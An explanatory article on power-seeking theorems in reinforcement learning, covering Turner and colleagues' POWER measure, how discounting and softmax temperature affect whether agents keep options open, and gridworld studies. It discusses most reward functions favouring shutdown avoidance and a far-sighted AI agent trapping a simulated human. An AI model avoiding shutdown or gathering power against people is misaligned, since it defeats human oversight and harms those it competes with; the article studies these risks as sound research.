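# Power-seeking in softmax and maximum-entropy agents: the effects of temperature and discounting

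## What do power, temperature and discounting mean for an artificial agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Several researchers have argued that a capable agent would tend to preserve itself and gather resources almost regardless of what its rewards were for, since it could achieve very little if it were shut down or had no resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates it into two claims. The first is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those aims. Thorstad notes that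 money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank to get it, so the second claim needs an argument beyond the first.

Part of that argument came from mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proof covers agents that always take the best available action, but Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is seldom optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, assume that a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal for its reward.

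Imperfect agents that choose partly at random, giving better options higher probability, are easy to describe exactly. The temperature sets how random the choice is, and the discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. It is not obvious how randomness should affect the preference for open options. It weakens the influence of reward, and the whole case for open options was that they help an agent earn reward. But an agent that picks blindly among outcomes will also land more often in a larger group of outcomes than in a smaller one.

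### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns numbers to states (or to actions taken in them). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves.

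Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. The state is the whole screen at one moment, and the actions are the joystick moves. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it never leaves. A state that leads back to itself whatever the agent does is called an absorbing state (Turner and colleagues say "terminal"), and it is the standard way to represent shutdown. They keep Pac-Man's rules of movement but drop its usual score, and ask what an agent would do under many different reward functions, most of which look nothing like the original game's.

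A much smaller environment is enough to raise most of the questions about randomness and delay. Call it the fork:

```
start --- stop -------> A
  |
  +--- continue ---> halfway state ---> B
                          |
                          +-----------> C
```

The outcomes A, B and C are all absorbing. "Stop" takes the agent straight to A, while "Continue" takes it to a halfway state where it must choose between B and C. Turner and Tadepalli describe the same choice with Pac-Man, who dies to a ghost if he goes left and can finish with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. In the simplest version, only the final outcomes carry reward, and the number attached to each outcome is its utility. The power-seeking question is how often an agent continues across many ways of assigning utilities to A, B and C.

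### Discounting

An agent with discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. A reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 now if γ = 0.5, and 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 9.70 if γ = 0.99. If the agent could instead have a reward of 2 immediately, it would take the 2 at γ = 0.5 and wait for the 10 at γ = 0.99.

The weights 1, γ, γ², and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which people often read as the agent's horizon. This gives a horizon of 2 steps at γ = 0.5 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the immediate reward. At γ = 1 the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so theorists usually compare policies by their average reward per step.

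In the fork, B and C are one step further away than A, so discounting reduces their value relative to A's. If A has a utility of 4 and γ is 0.5, then B or C must have a utility of 8 for continuing to be worth as much as stopping.

### Temperature and the softmax rule

The softmax rule turns a list of utilities into a list of probabilities. With utilities u₁, u₂, … and temperature α, the probability of option i is

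P(i) = exp(uᵢ/α) / [exp(u₁/α) + exp(u₂/α) + …].

For three options with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Temperature α | Utility 10 | Utility 5 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| 5 (middle) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 100 (high) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |

As α falls towards 0, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser. As α grows without limit, all options become equally likely, whatever their utilities. Many authors write the rule with the inverse temperature, β = 1/α, so a high β means the agent nearly always chooses the best option.

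Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 1,000 to all three leaves the table unchanged. The odds between two options whose utilities differ by 5 are exp(5/α) to 1, or 148 to 1 at α = 1 and 1.05 to 1 at α = 100. Doubling every utility has the same effect as halving the temperature. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) make the related point in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that one can eliminate the temperature by rescaling the rewards. A temperature is therefore high or low only relative to the spread of rewards in a task, and α = 1 may produce near-perfect choice in one experiment and near-random choice in another.

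### Where the rule comes from

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics. When a physical system is in contact with a heat source, the probability of each state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. This is called the Boltzmann distribution, and replacing negative energy with utility gives the softmax rule. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) points out that the logit model, which economists use for choices among separate alternatives, has the same form.

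Psychologists arrived at the softmax rule in a different way. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human movement for robots, shows that this axiom yields the softmax if every option has an underlying reward and its desirability is an exponential function of that reward. This models a person as "noisily rational", often making mistakes that lose little reward but rarely making ones that lose a lot. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), however, argues that noise alone cannot account for all the ways in which humans fall short of the best choice.

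Luce's axiom also leads to the duplicates problem. Suppose an agent faces two equally good options and takes each half the time. If one of them is listed twice, each of the three entries gets a third, so the duplicated option's share rises from a half to two thirds although its worth hasn't changed. This matters when asking whether agents favour larger sets of options, because part of any such tendency in a softmax agent may come from how finely the modeller has divided up the outcomes.

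In reinforcement learning, the softmax rule was first used for exploration. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never find out that another is better. The simplest fix, the ε-greedy strategy, is to act at random a small fraction ε of the time, but these random choices are as likely to pick a terrible action as a nearly-best one. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in the section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation*, recommends softmax selection to spread exploration over the promising actions, and notes that the temperature can be lowered as learning proceeds. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the softmax the field's default model of random choice and lists its uses in exploration, in widely used training algorithms such as soft actor-critic, in methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour, and in the preference model behind reinforcement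 learning from human feedback.

Pitis also defends the softmax rule on principle, comparing it with ε-greedy. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, for example, ε-greedy gives the better action a probability of 95% and the worse one 5%, odds of 19 to 1. If a third action is added that beats both, the original two get 3.3% each, so the odds between them fall to 1 to 1. Under softmax, those odds would stay the same. Pitis adds that this consistency is desirable only when the actions are independent of each other, and not when some are redundant, which is the duplicates problem again.

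### Four ways to choose at random

The term "softmax agent" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the agent samples from or what it considers when valuing its options, so four rules need separate names.

- An outcome softmax makes one draw among whole outcomes or plans, each with probability proportional to exp(utility/α).
- An action softmax draws an action at every state with probability proportional to exp(optimal action value/α), where the optimal action value is the discounted reward that would follow if the agent took that action and played perfectly afterwards.
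- A maximum-entropy policy is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its own action choices.
- A KL-regularised policy is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward minus α times its divergence from a fixed reference policy.

In the fork, an agent with an outcome softmax draws once from A, B and C. An agent with an action softmax first draws between "stop" and "continue", and it values "continue" as though it were certain to choose the better of B and C next. In fact, it will draw at random again at the halfway state. The agent therefore predicts its environment perfectly but does not account for its own future mistakes.

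Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its formula is H = −Σ p ln p, which gives 0 when one action is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives the full maximum-entropy objective, in which the agent collects at each step its reward plus a coefficient times the entropy of its policy in the current state, with the same discount on both parts. The entropy an agent expects to collect at later states therefore affects an action's value now, which is not the case in an action softmax. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) distinguishes "soft" values, which include the later entropy, from "hard" values, which assume the best choice at every later step. Pitis interprets the choice of soft values more philosophically,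 as a designer's decision that the agent should value its own ability to choose.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities p departs from another, q. It equals Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two agree. Schulman and colleagues subtract α times this divergence from the reward at each step. They observe that when the reference policy q is uniform, this gives the ordinary entropy bonus up to a constant. The constant is α ln n, where n is the number of available actions, so the two objectives differ only by a constant if every state offers the same number of actions, but not otherwise.

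The literature uses these names inconsistently. Schulman and colleagues use "Boltzmann policy" for the rule derived from the KL penalty, while the 2021 navigation paper uses it only for the action softmax. A claim about "Boltzmann agents" can therefore hold for one rule but not another.

### POWER and power

Turner and colleagues needed a measure of how much a state lets an agent do. They took up a view from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treated each reward function as a goal. The POWER of a state, which they set in capitals, is the optimal value that an agent can obtain from that state, averaged over many reward functions and put on a per-step scale:

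POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and has no control over that reward. The factor in front divides by the sum of the remaining weights, γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is a weighted average of future reward.

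Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An absorbing state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose to stay permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the fork, A has a POWER of 1/2 and the halfway state has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so "continue" is the POWER-seeking action. In other environments, POWER depends on γ. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state that it must leave immediately, so it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. That state's POWER is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 at γ = 0.99.

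POWER depends even more on the choice of distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives reward only at shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

The definition also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a person choose a winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. For limited agents, they replace the optimal policy with the one the agent would follow for each reward function. Their example has five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding a single right action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. An agent that has found the three easy final states has 3/4, and one that knows all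 five has 5/6. Under this version, an agent can gain POWER by learning, even if it stays in the same state.

None of this is power over people, because a Markov decision process contains a single agent and any humans in it are part of the transition rule, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. An agent with high POWER is well placed to get what its reward function favours, which, as Thorstad points out, could just as well be benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why this happens. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic than Thorstad to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and argues that it gets something important right. Although in many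 situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options at all, the paper suggests that the idea will probably predict behaviour better where an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

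## What was proved for optimal agents, and where does discounting enter?

Turner and colleagues work out what most agents would do by comparing lists of how much time an agent will spend in each state. In a finite environment with a fixed discount factor, each policy produces one such list, and a reward function assigns a value to the time spent in each state. The early versions of their paper assume that every state's reward is drawn independently from a single distribution. The final version, from 2021, uses a different counting method that covers any distribution of rewards.

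### Visit distributions

The list for a policy is its visit distribution. It gives the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. In the fork, the agent has three routes, and at γ = 0.9 their visit distributions are:

| Route | Start | A | Halfway | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Continue, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

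Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The value of a route is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. An optimal agent takes the route with the highest value.

Some routes in larger environments are never strictly best, whatever the rewards and discount factor. The theorems exclude these "dominated" routes. None of the three routes in the fork is dominated, since each is best when its final outcome is the only state with positive reward.

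### Orbits and the swapping argument

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we get by assigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. With five states and five different rewards, as in the fork, an orbit has 120 members.

Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour continuing if, in every orbit, at least as many members make continuing optimal as make stopping optimal. Members that make both optimal are not counted. The definition allows an orbit to split evenly, but it fails if even one orbit favours stopping. It also works for uncertainty about rewards, in which case one shuffles a whole distribution over reward functions.

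The proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. A fully patient agent in the fork cares only about the final outcome. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. A receives the 5 in two of them, so two assignments favour stopping. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each of these into an assignment that favours continuing, because B now has the 5. Two different assignments can never become the same one, because swapping again restores the original. Therefore, at least as many assignments favour continuing as favour stopping.

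Swapping A with C instead produces a separate set of deals that favour continuing, so continuing is favoured by at least two to one. Here the count is four to two.

The general proof requires only a way to rearrange rewards among outcomes that turns every reward function favoring the smaller set of options into one favoring the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli later used this argument to extend the result to agents that are far from optimal, including ones that choose partly at random.

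### Results for every discount factor

When γ is below 1, the states an agent passes through also affect its return, so the swap has to map whole routes, not just their endings. Turner and colleagues therefore require the larger set of visit distributions to contain a copy of the smaller set, meaning that some relabelling of the states turns every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

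The fork fails this test because no relabelling can turn the row for stopping into a row for continuing. Beyond the start, the row for stopping has a single entry of 9, while each row for continuing has two entries, 0.9 and 8.1, that also sum to 9.

Because of this failure, stopping can be optimal for most assignments of rewards to states. Suppose γ is still 0.9 and the rewards are 0, 0.92, 0.996, 0.9998 and 1. Of the 120 possible assignments, 70 make stopping optimal and 50 make continuing optimal. The agent continues if A gets the 0 and stops if the halfway state gets it. These cases cancel out, with 24 assignments each. In the other 72, continuing earns a weighted average of the halfway state's reward and the better of B's and C's. The rewards are spaced so that the lower of these two usually brings the average below A's reward, which makes stopping optimal in 46 assignments and continuing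 optimal in 26. One can build an orbit like this for any γ strictly between 0 and 1 by moving the four high rewards closer together.

Adding a waiting state between "stop" and A repairs the fork by making both actions lead through one intermediate state. The row for stopping then contains 1, 0.9 and 8.1, like the rows for continuing. Swapping the two intermediate states, and A with B, turns any reward function that favours stopping into one that favours continuing. So at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour continuing as favour stopping, at every discount factor.

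Turner and colleagues prove two results. The first is that, for most reward distributions, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its visit distributions contain a copy of the other's. The second is that an action that keeps more options open tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. The optimality claim also requires that the agent can't reach the states behind one action by taking the other. If rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution and the larger set of options has a spare one that isn't dominated, the preference is strict for 0 < γ < 1.

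Copies are hard to find outside deliberately symmetrical examples. A robot that avoids being switched off may have many futures, but being switched off takes one step and leads to one unchanging state. For one of the robot's other futures to be an exact copy, it would also have to reach an unchanging state in one step.

### Results for a fully patient agent

The copying condition becomes much easier to meet at γ = 1. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. In the fork, the three rows become 100% in A, 100% in B and 100% in C. The halfway state drops out because the agent visits it only once, and A's row is now a copy of B's.

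In a deterministic environment, the long-run patterns that matter are cycles, and an absorbing state is a cycle of length one. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER at γ = 1 depends only on which cycles the agent can reach. They also prove that agents maximising average reward per step tend to end up in the larger of two sets of cycles, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and neither set shares states with the remaining cycles. Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular absorbing state when they could reach another. If that absorbing state represents shutdown, most reward functions favour avoiding it.

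An early version of the paper quantifies this with a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The grid has 11 states, and the agent can remain in any of them. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding any given state. The fraction is the same if the agent must act to avoid being forced into that state, however long or complicated the action, because a fully patient agent does not discount later rewards.

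The fraction also depends on how the modeller defines the states. This is the same duplicates problem that arises in softmax choice. If the modeller replaces the shutdown state in this grid with ten shutdown states, each with its own reward, half of all reward functions favour some form of shutdown.

Cycles of different lengths are not copies of each other, so the theorem can't be applied by simply counting cycles. Turner and colleagues conjecture that with uniform rewards, a longer cycle is less likely than a shorter one to be the best. The reward from a long cycle is an average of many draws, which is rarely very high.

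### The fork at every discount factor

The general theorems leave the original fork unsettled for γ between 0 and 1, but with a specific distribution of rewards one can work out the answer directly. Let the rewards of A, the halfway state, B and C be a, h, b and c, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The reward at the start is the same whatever the agent does. Beyond it, the two actions are worth:

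- stop: γa/(1 − γ)
- continue: γh + γ² max(b, c)/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that continuing is better when

(1 − γ)h + γ max(b, c) > a.

The left side always lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that a uniform number a falls below some value x in that range is simply x. The probability that continuing is optimal is therefore the average of the left side. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3, which gives

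(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

Continuing is optimal for half of all reward functions when the agent is myopic, 58% at γ = 0.5, 65% at γ = 0.9, and two thirds when the agent is fully patient. The early version gives a matching formula for a similar example, with probability (3 − γ)/6 for the lone route and (3 + γ)/12 for each of the other two.

By contrast, the halfway state's POWER stays at 2/3 and A's at 1/2 for every value of γ. A myopic agent at the start is no more likely to take the action that leads to more POWER than to take the other action. In this example, discounting affects how often agents seek POWER but doesn't change the POWER of either state.

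Longer delays make discounting matter more. If the agent must pass through n states, counting the halfway state, before it reaches B or C, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/2 + γⁿ/6 that continuing is optimal. With n = 10, continuing is optimal for 56% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 and 65% at γ = 0.99.

These figures assume that the states along the way draw their rewards from the same distribution as the final outcomes. If the halfway state always has a reward of 0, the probability that continuing is optimal at the original fork is 2γ/3 instead, and stopping is optimal more often when γ is below 3/4. The shape of the distribution also matters. The early version describes an environment in which two routes are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that a reward falls below x with probability x², one route is optimal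 with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. This is 50% at γ = 0 and γ = 1 but about 54% at γ = 0.5. The structure of the environment therefore does not always determine which action most agents would take.

### Discount factors just below 1

Practical agents discount future rewards, so it matters whether the results at γ = 1 also hold at values like γ = 0.99. The results for POWER hold when γ is close enough to 1, because POWER is continuous in γ, including at γ = 1.

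For a fixed policy, each entry in the visit distribution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), so none can exceed that. Multiplying an entry by 1 − γ cancels this growth and leaves a curve whose slope stays bounded as γ approaches 1. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a single bound covers them all. POWER comes from taking the highest of these curves for each reward function and then averaging over reward functions, and neither step can make the slope steeper than the bound. If two states differ in POWER by d at γ = 1 and the slope is never steeper than L, their order stays the same as long as 1 − γ is less than d/(2L).

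L depends on the environment, however, and can be very large, so γ may have to be very close to 1 to be "close enough". Suppose a state leads through a corridor of 100 forced steps to a choice between two absorbing states. With uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues' formula for delay gives this state a POWER of 1/2 + γ¹⁰⁰/6, which is 0.67 at γ = 1, 0.56 at γ = 0.99 and barely above 0.50 at γ = 0.9.

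For behaviour, the effect of delay also changes between γ = 1 and γ slightly below 1. An agent that maximises its average reward per step could wander for a thousand steps before settling down, because no finite delay changes that average. With γ slightly below 1, each of those steps affects the return the agent maximises. The early version proves that for continuous reward distributions, the probability that an option is optimal also changes continuously with γ. An option that is strictly more likely than another to be optimal at γ = 1 therefore remains so for γ slightly below 1, though the theorem again gives no general threshold.

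Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources goes well beyond their theorems, which don't define resources or include a second agent that could lose out.

### When the optimal action depends on γ

In some environments, the discount factor doesn't affect what an optimal agent does. If the agent could step directly from the start to A, B or C and had to stay there, it would pick the one with the highest reward at every γ above 0. In the original fork, the choice can depend on γ. If the reward is 0.6 at A, 0.2 at the halfway state and 1 at the better of B and C, the agent stops at A when γ is below 0.5 and continues past the halfway state when γ is above 0.5.

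The early version of the paper contains an exact test for environments without chance. Some reward function makes the optimal action at the start depend on γ if and only if the following holds:

- The agent can step from the start to a state x or a state y.
- Some state z is one step beyond y but not one step beyond x.
- Either the agent cannot step directly from the start to z, or x leads neither to itself nor to y.

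In other words, we must be able to set up a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In the fork, x is A, y is the halfway state and z is B.

As γ rises, the optimal policy for a given reward function may change several times. The paper shows that the ranking of any two routes can reverse at most 2|S| − 1 times, where |S| is the number of states. Eventually, one policy stays optimal for every higher γ below 1, and this is called a Blackwell optimal policy. The γ at which this happens depends on the reward function, and no single γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. For example, if A gives a reward of 0.995, the halfway state gives 0 and B gives 1, the agent continues to B only when γ passes 0.995.

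Turner and colleagues also show how to take any reward function and discount factor and construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount factor. The construction moves future value into present reward. For example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for the halfway state, 1 for B and less than 1 for C, the agent continues to the halfway state. An agent with γ = 0.1 will do the same if the rewards are 5.4 for A, 8.2 for the halfway state and 9 for B. The halfway state now has a high reward of its own, so even a very impatient agent prefers to go there. Turner (2022) mentions this transfer of incentives among the results in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. A low discount factor therefore makes an agent less inclined to keep its options open only if its rewards stay the same.

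### More POWER but a worse choice

The theorems do not show that optimal agents head for whichever states have the most POWER. Turner came close to reading them this way at first, until Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner published under his forum name, corrected this reading with an example that Shah had suggested.

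A school leaver can go to college, which leads to one of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or on to college. All three careers can therefore be reached from trade school, but only two from college. If each career's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient, trade school has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, and college has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the highest of two.

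Each career is the best one for a third of reward functions. Trade school is the optimal first step only for the third that favor the career it leads to. For the rest, it wastes time, and going straight to college is optimal. So although trade school has more POWER, it is optimal with probability 1/3, while college is optimal with probability 2/3.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the agent can reach college through either action, and the result about optimality excludes that kind of overlap. But we can't predict what optimal agents will do from a high POWER score alone. TurnTrout concludes that we must also know where the agent starts, since a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

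In reply, Kosoy suggested a reason to value such states anyway. If the agent's map is slightly wrong, a direct route may fail, but a state with paths to most other states is likely to keep those connections. The theorems leave out this advantage because they assume that the agent has a perfect map and can plan any number of steps ahead. TurnTrout distinguishes a low discount factor from a limited ability to look ahead, and agrees that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent with limited look-ahead.

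### POWER in gridworlds

Discounting can also change which states have the most POWER. In an example from the early version of the paper, one state offers an immediate choice between two absorbing states, while another offers a choice among three after one step. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more POWER when γ is above 2/3.

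In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied the same effect in larger environments. Their main example is a maze of 31 cells on a 7 × 7 grid, in which the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each cell's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They sampled many reward functions, computed the optimal policy for each, and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell. They repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

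At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions throughout the maze, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. The theory predicts this, because a nearly myopic agent's POWER depends only on how many cells it can be in after one step. At γ = 0 exactly, a dead end with two choices (leave or stay) would have a POWER of 2/3, a corridor cell with three choices 3/4, and a junction with four choices 4/5. At γ = 0.99, the high values are concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. One junction that is as good as any other for a nearly myopic agent is at least 10 steps from the far corner, while a more central one is within 7 steps of every cell. An irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same shift. Gladstone AI, where Harris worked, has released the code as POWERplay.

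The colours on each map run from its own lowest value to its own highest, so they show how the cells rank but not how much they differ, and can make POWER look more concentrated than it is. At γ = 1, every cell in the maze would have the same POWER, 31/32, because the agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere and stay there. At γ = 0.99, Turner and colleagues' bound for states that can reach each other in one step implies that neighbouring cells differ by about 0.01 at most. A patient agent's POWER is highest in the centre of the maze, but the agent loses little by being a few cells away. The maps also assume optimal play and uniform rewards. They show how valuable each cell is on average, which the college example shows is different from how often agents would go there.

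Harris and simonsdsuo then added a second agent, which bears more directly on the conjecture about resources. The first agent represents a human and learns optimal policies for its sampled rewards. The second represents a powerful AI and then learns to respond to those fixed policies, with rewards unrelated to the human's. Across all pairs of positions in the maze, states that were better for one agent tended to be worse for the other. The correlation between their POWER was −0.54 at γ = 0.1 and −0.32 at γ = 0.99, so greater patience alone reduced the conflict.

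This changed when the two agents could no longer occupy the same cell. The correlation became −0.45 at both discount factors, so short-sighted agents were in less conflict than before and far-sighted agents were in more. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI, however, had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. When Harris and simonsdsuo varied γ, they noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above 0.9.

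## Do softmax agents still favour the larger set of options?

The swapping argument also applies to softmax agents, because moving a high reward from A to B also shifts their choices from A to B, though less reliably than for an optimal agent. How strongly a softmax agent favours the larger set depends on whether it draws at random from whole outcomes or from single actions. On the fork, an agent that draws from whole outcomes continues with an average probability of 2/3 at every temperature, but for an agent that draws one action at a time, the average falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as the temperature rises.

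### Retargetable choice rules

Turner and Tadepalli state the general condition. A choice rule takes a setting, such as a utility function, and assigns probabilities to a small set of options S and a large set L. The rule is retargetable from S to L if a rearrangement turns every setting that makes S more likely than L into one that makes L more likely than S. Suppose n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice. Each setting that favours S then has n partners of its own that favour L, so in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour L as favour S.

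The setting does not have to be a utility function. In one of the paper's examples, it is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks S only if the number is 1. Swapping the 1 for any other number changes the choice, so the rule is retargetable. A rule that always picks S is not retargetable, because no setting changes its choice. A rule that gives every outcome the same probability counts as retargetable because it never favours S, though the name is a little misleading here, since no setting changes those probabilities.

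Turner and Tadepalli prove a result for an outcome softmax. Suppose L contains n copies of S, and each copy can be swapped with S without changing the other copies or the list of available outcomes as a whole. Then, at every temperature above 0, at least n times as many members of every orbit favour L as favour S.

The proof is short. Suppose S is likelier than L under a utility function u, and let u′ be the function we get by swapping the utilities of S with those of one copy, L₁. Then

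P(L | u′) ≥ P(L₁ | u′) = P(S | u) > P(L | u) ≥ P(L₁ | u) = P(S | u′),

so L is likelier than S under u′. The two equalities hold because a softmax agent looks only at the utility of an outcome and not at its label. The outer inequalities hold because a set is at least as likely as any part of it. Swapping S with a different copy gives a different u′, since a different copy ends up as the likeliest.

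This argument works for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, so it doesn't need the exponential function. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include agents that minimise utility, agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best, and satisficers, which pick at random among all options above some threshold. Thorstad groups their paper with the theorems that build on the 2021 model, and expects many of his objections to that model to carry over.

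### The fork at different temperatures

Consider the fork with no discounting and with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which we can assign to A, B and C in six ways. "Continue" leads to two outcomes and "stop" to one, so the theorem applies with n = 2. Turner and Tadepalli calculate the probabilities at a temperature of 1, where the agent almost always picks the outcome with a utility of 10. It is more likely to continue than to stop in four of the six assignments, exactly like an optimal agent. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

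| Temperature α | P(continue) if A has 10 | if A has 5 | if A has 0 | Orbit count | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 4/6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 33.5% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 4/6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 49.4% | 69.3% | 81.4% | 4/6 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 58.1% | 67.4% | 74.6% | 6/6 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 65.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 6/6 | 2/3 |

The orbit count changes when the agent becomes more likely to continue even though A is the best outcome. Stopping is likelier than continuing as long as

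exp(10/α) > exp(5/α) + 1.

Writing x for exp(5/α) turns this into x² > x + 1, which holds when x is above the golden ratio, about 1.618. The threshold is therefore α = 5/ln 1.618, or about 10.4. Above this temperature, all six assignments favour continuing.

The mean probability is the same at every temperature. In each assignment, the probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1. Over the six assignments, each outcome receives each utility equally often, alongside the same utilities for the other two outcomes, so each has an average probability of 1/3. The average for B and C together is therefore 2/3. If "continue" led to 1,000 outcomes instead of two, the same argument would give 1,000/1,001.

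The theorem considers only which action is more likely, so a probability of 50.1% counts as much as one of 99.9%. An agent at α = 20 may therefore look more inclined to keep its options open than one at α = 1, because it favours doing so under every assignment of utilities. But raising the temperature from 1 to 20 makes the agent much more likely to continue when A is the best outcome and less likely to continue when it is not, and these changes cancel exactly.

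The reason for the 2/3 changes with temperature. At low temperatures, the agent usually continues because the best outcome is usually B or C. At very high temperatures, the utilities barely affect its choice, and it continues two thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes are reached by continuing.

Ties can also make the orbit count hard to interpret. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always continues in the two assignments where A is worth 0, and continues half the time in the other four. Two assignments therefore favour continuing, none favour stopping and four are ties. The mean probability of continuing is again 2/3.

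If the smaller side has a single outcome, raising the temperature α never reduces the number of orbit members that favour the larger side. The single outcome is more likely than all the others together only if the sum of exp(−gap/α) over the others is less than 1, where each gap is how much better the single outcome is than that other outcome. Each term with a positive gap grows with α, so an orbit member that has switched to favouring the larger side never switches back as α rises.

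### Discounting and dominated plans

The discount factor affects whether L contains copies of S, though it doesn't appear in the theorem's conclusion. When γ is below 1, the agent draws from whole plans, each with its own visit distribution. In the fork, the plan for stopping then has no copy among the plans for continuing.

Without copies, the temperature can reverse which choice is favoured in most of an orbit's assignments. In the earlier orbit at γ = 0.9, stopping is optimal for 70 of the 120 assignments. At a very low temperature, an outcome softmax favours the optimal choice, which is stopping in those 70. At a high enough temperature, it favours continuing in all 120, because two of the three plans involve continuing.

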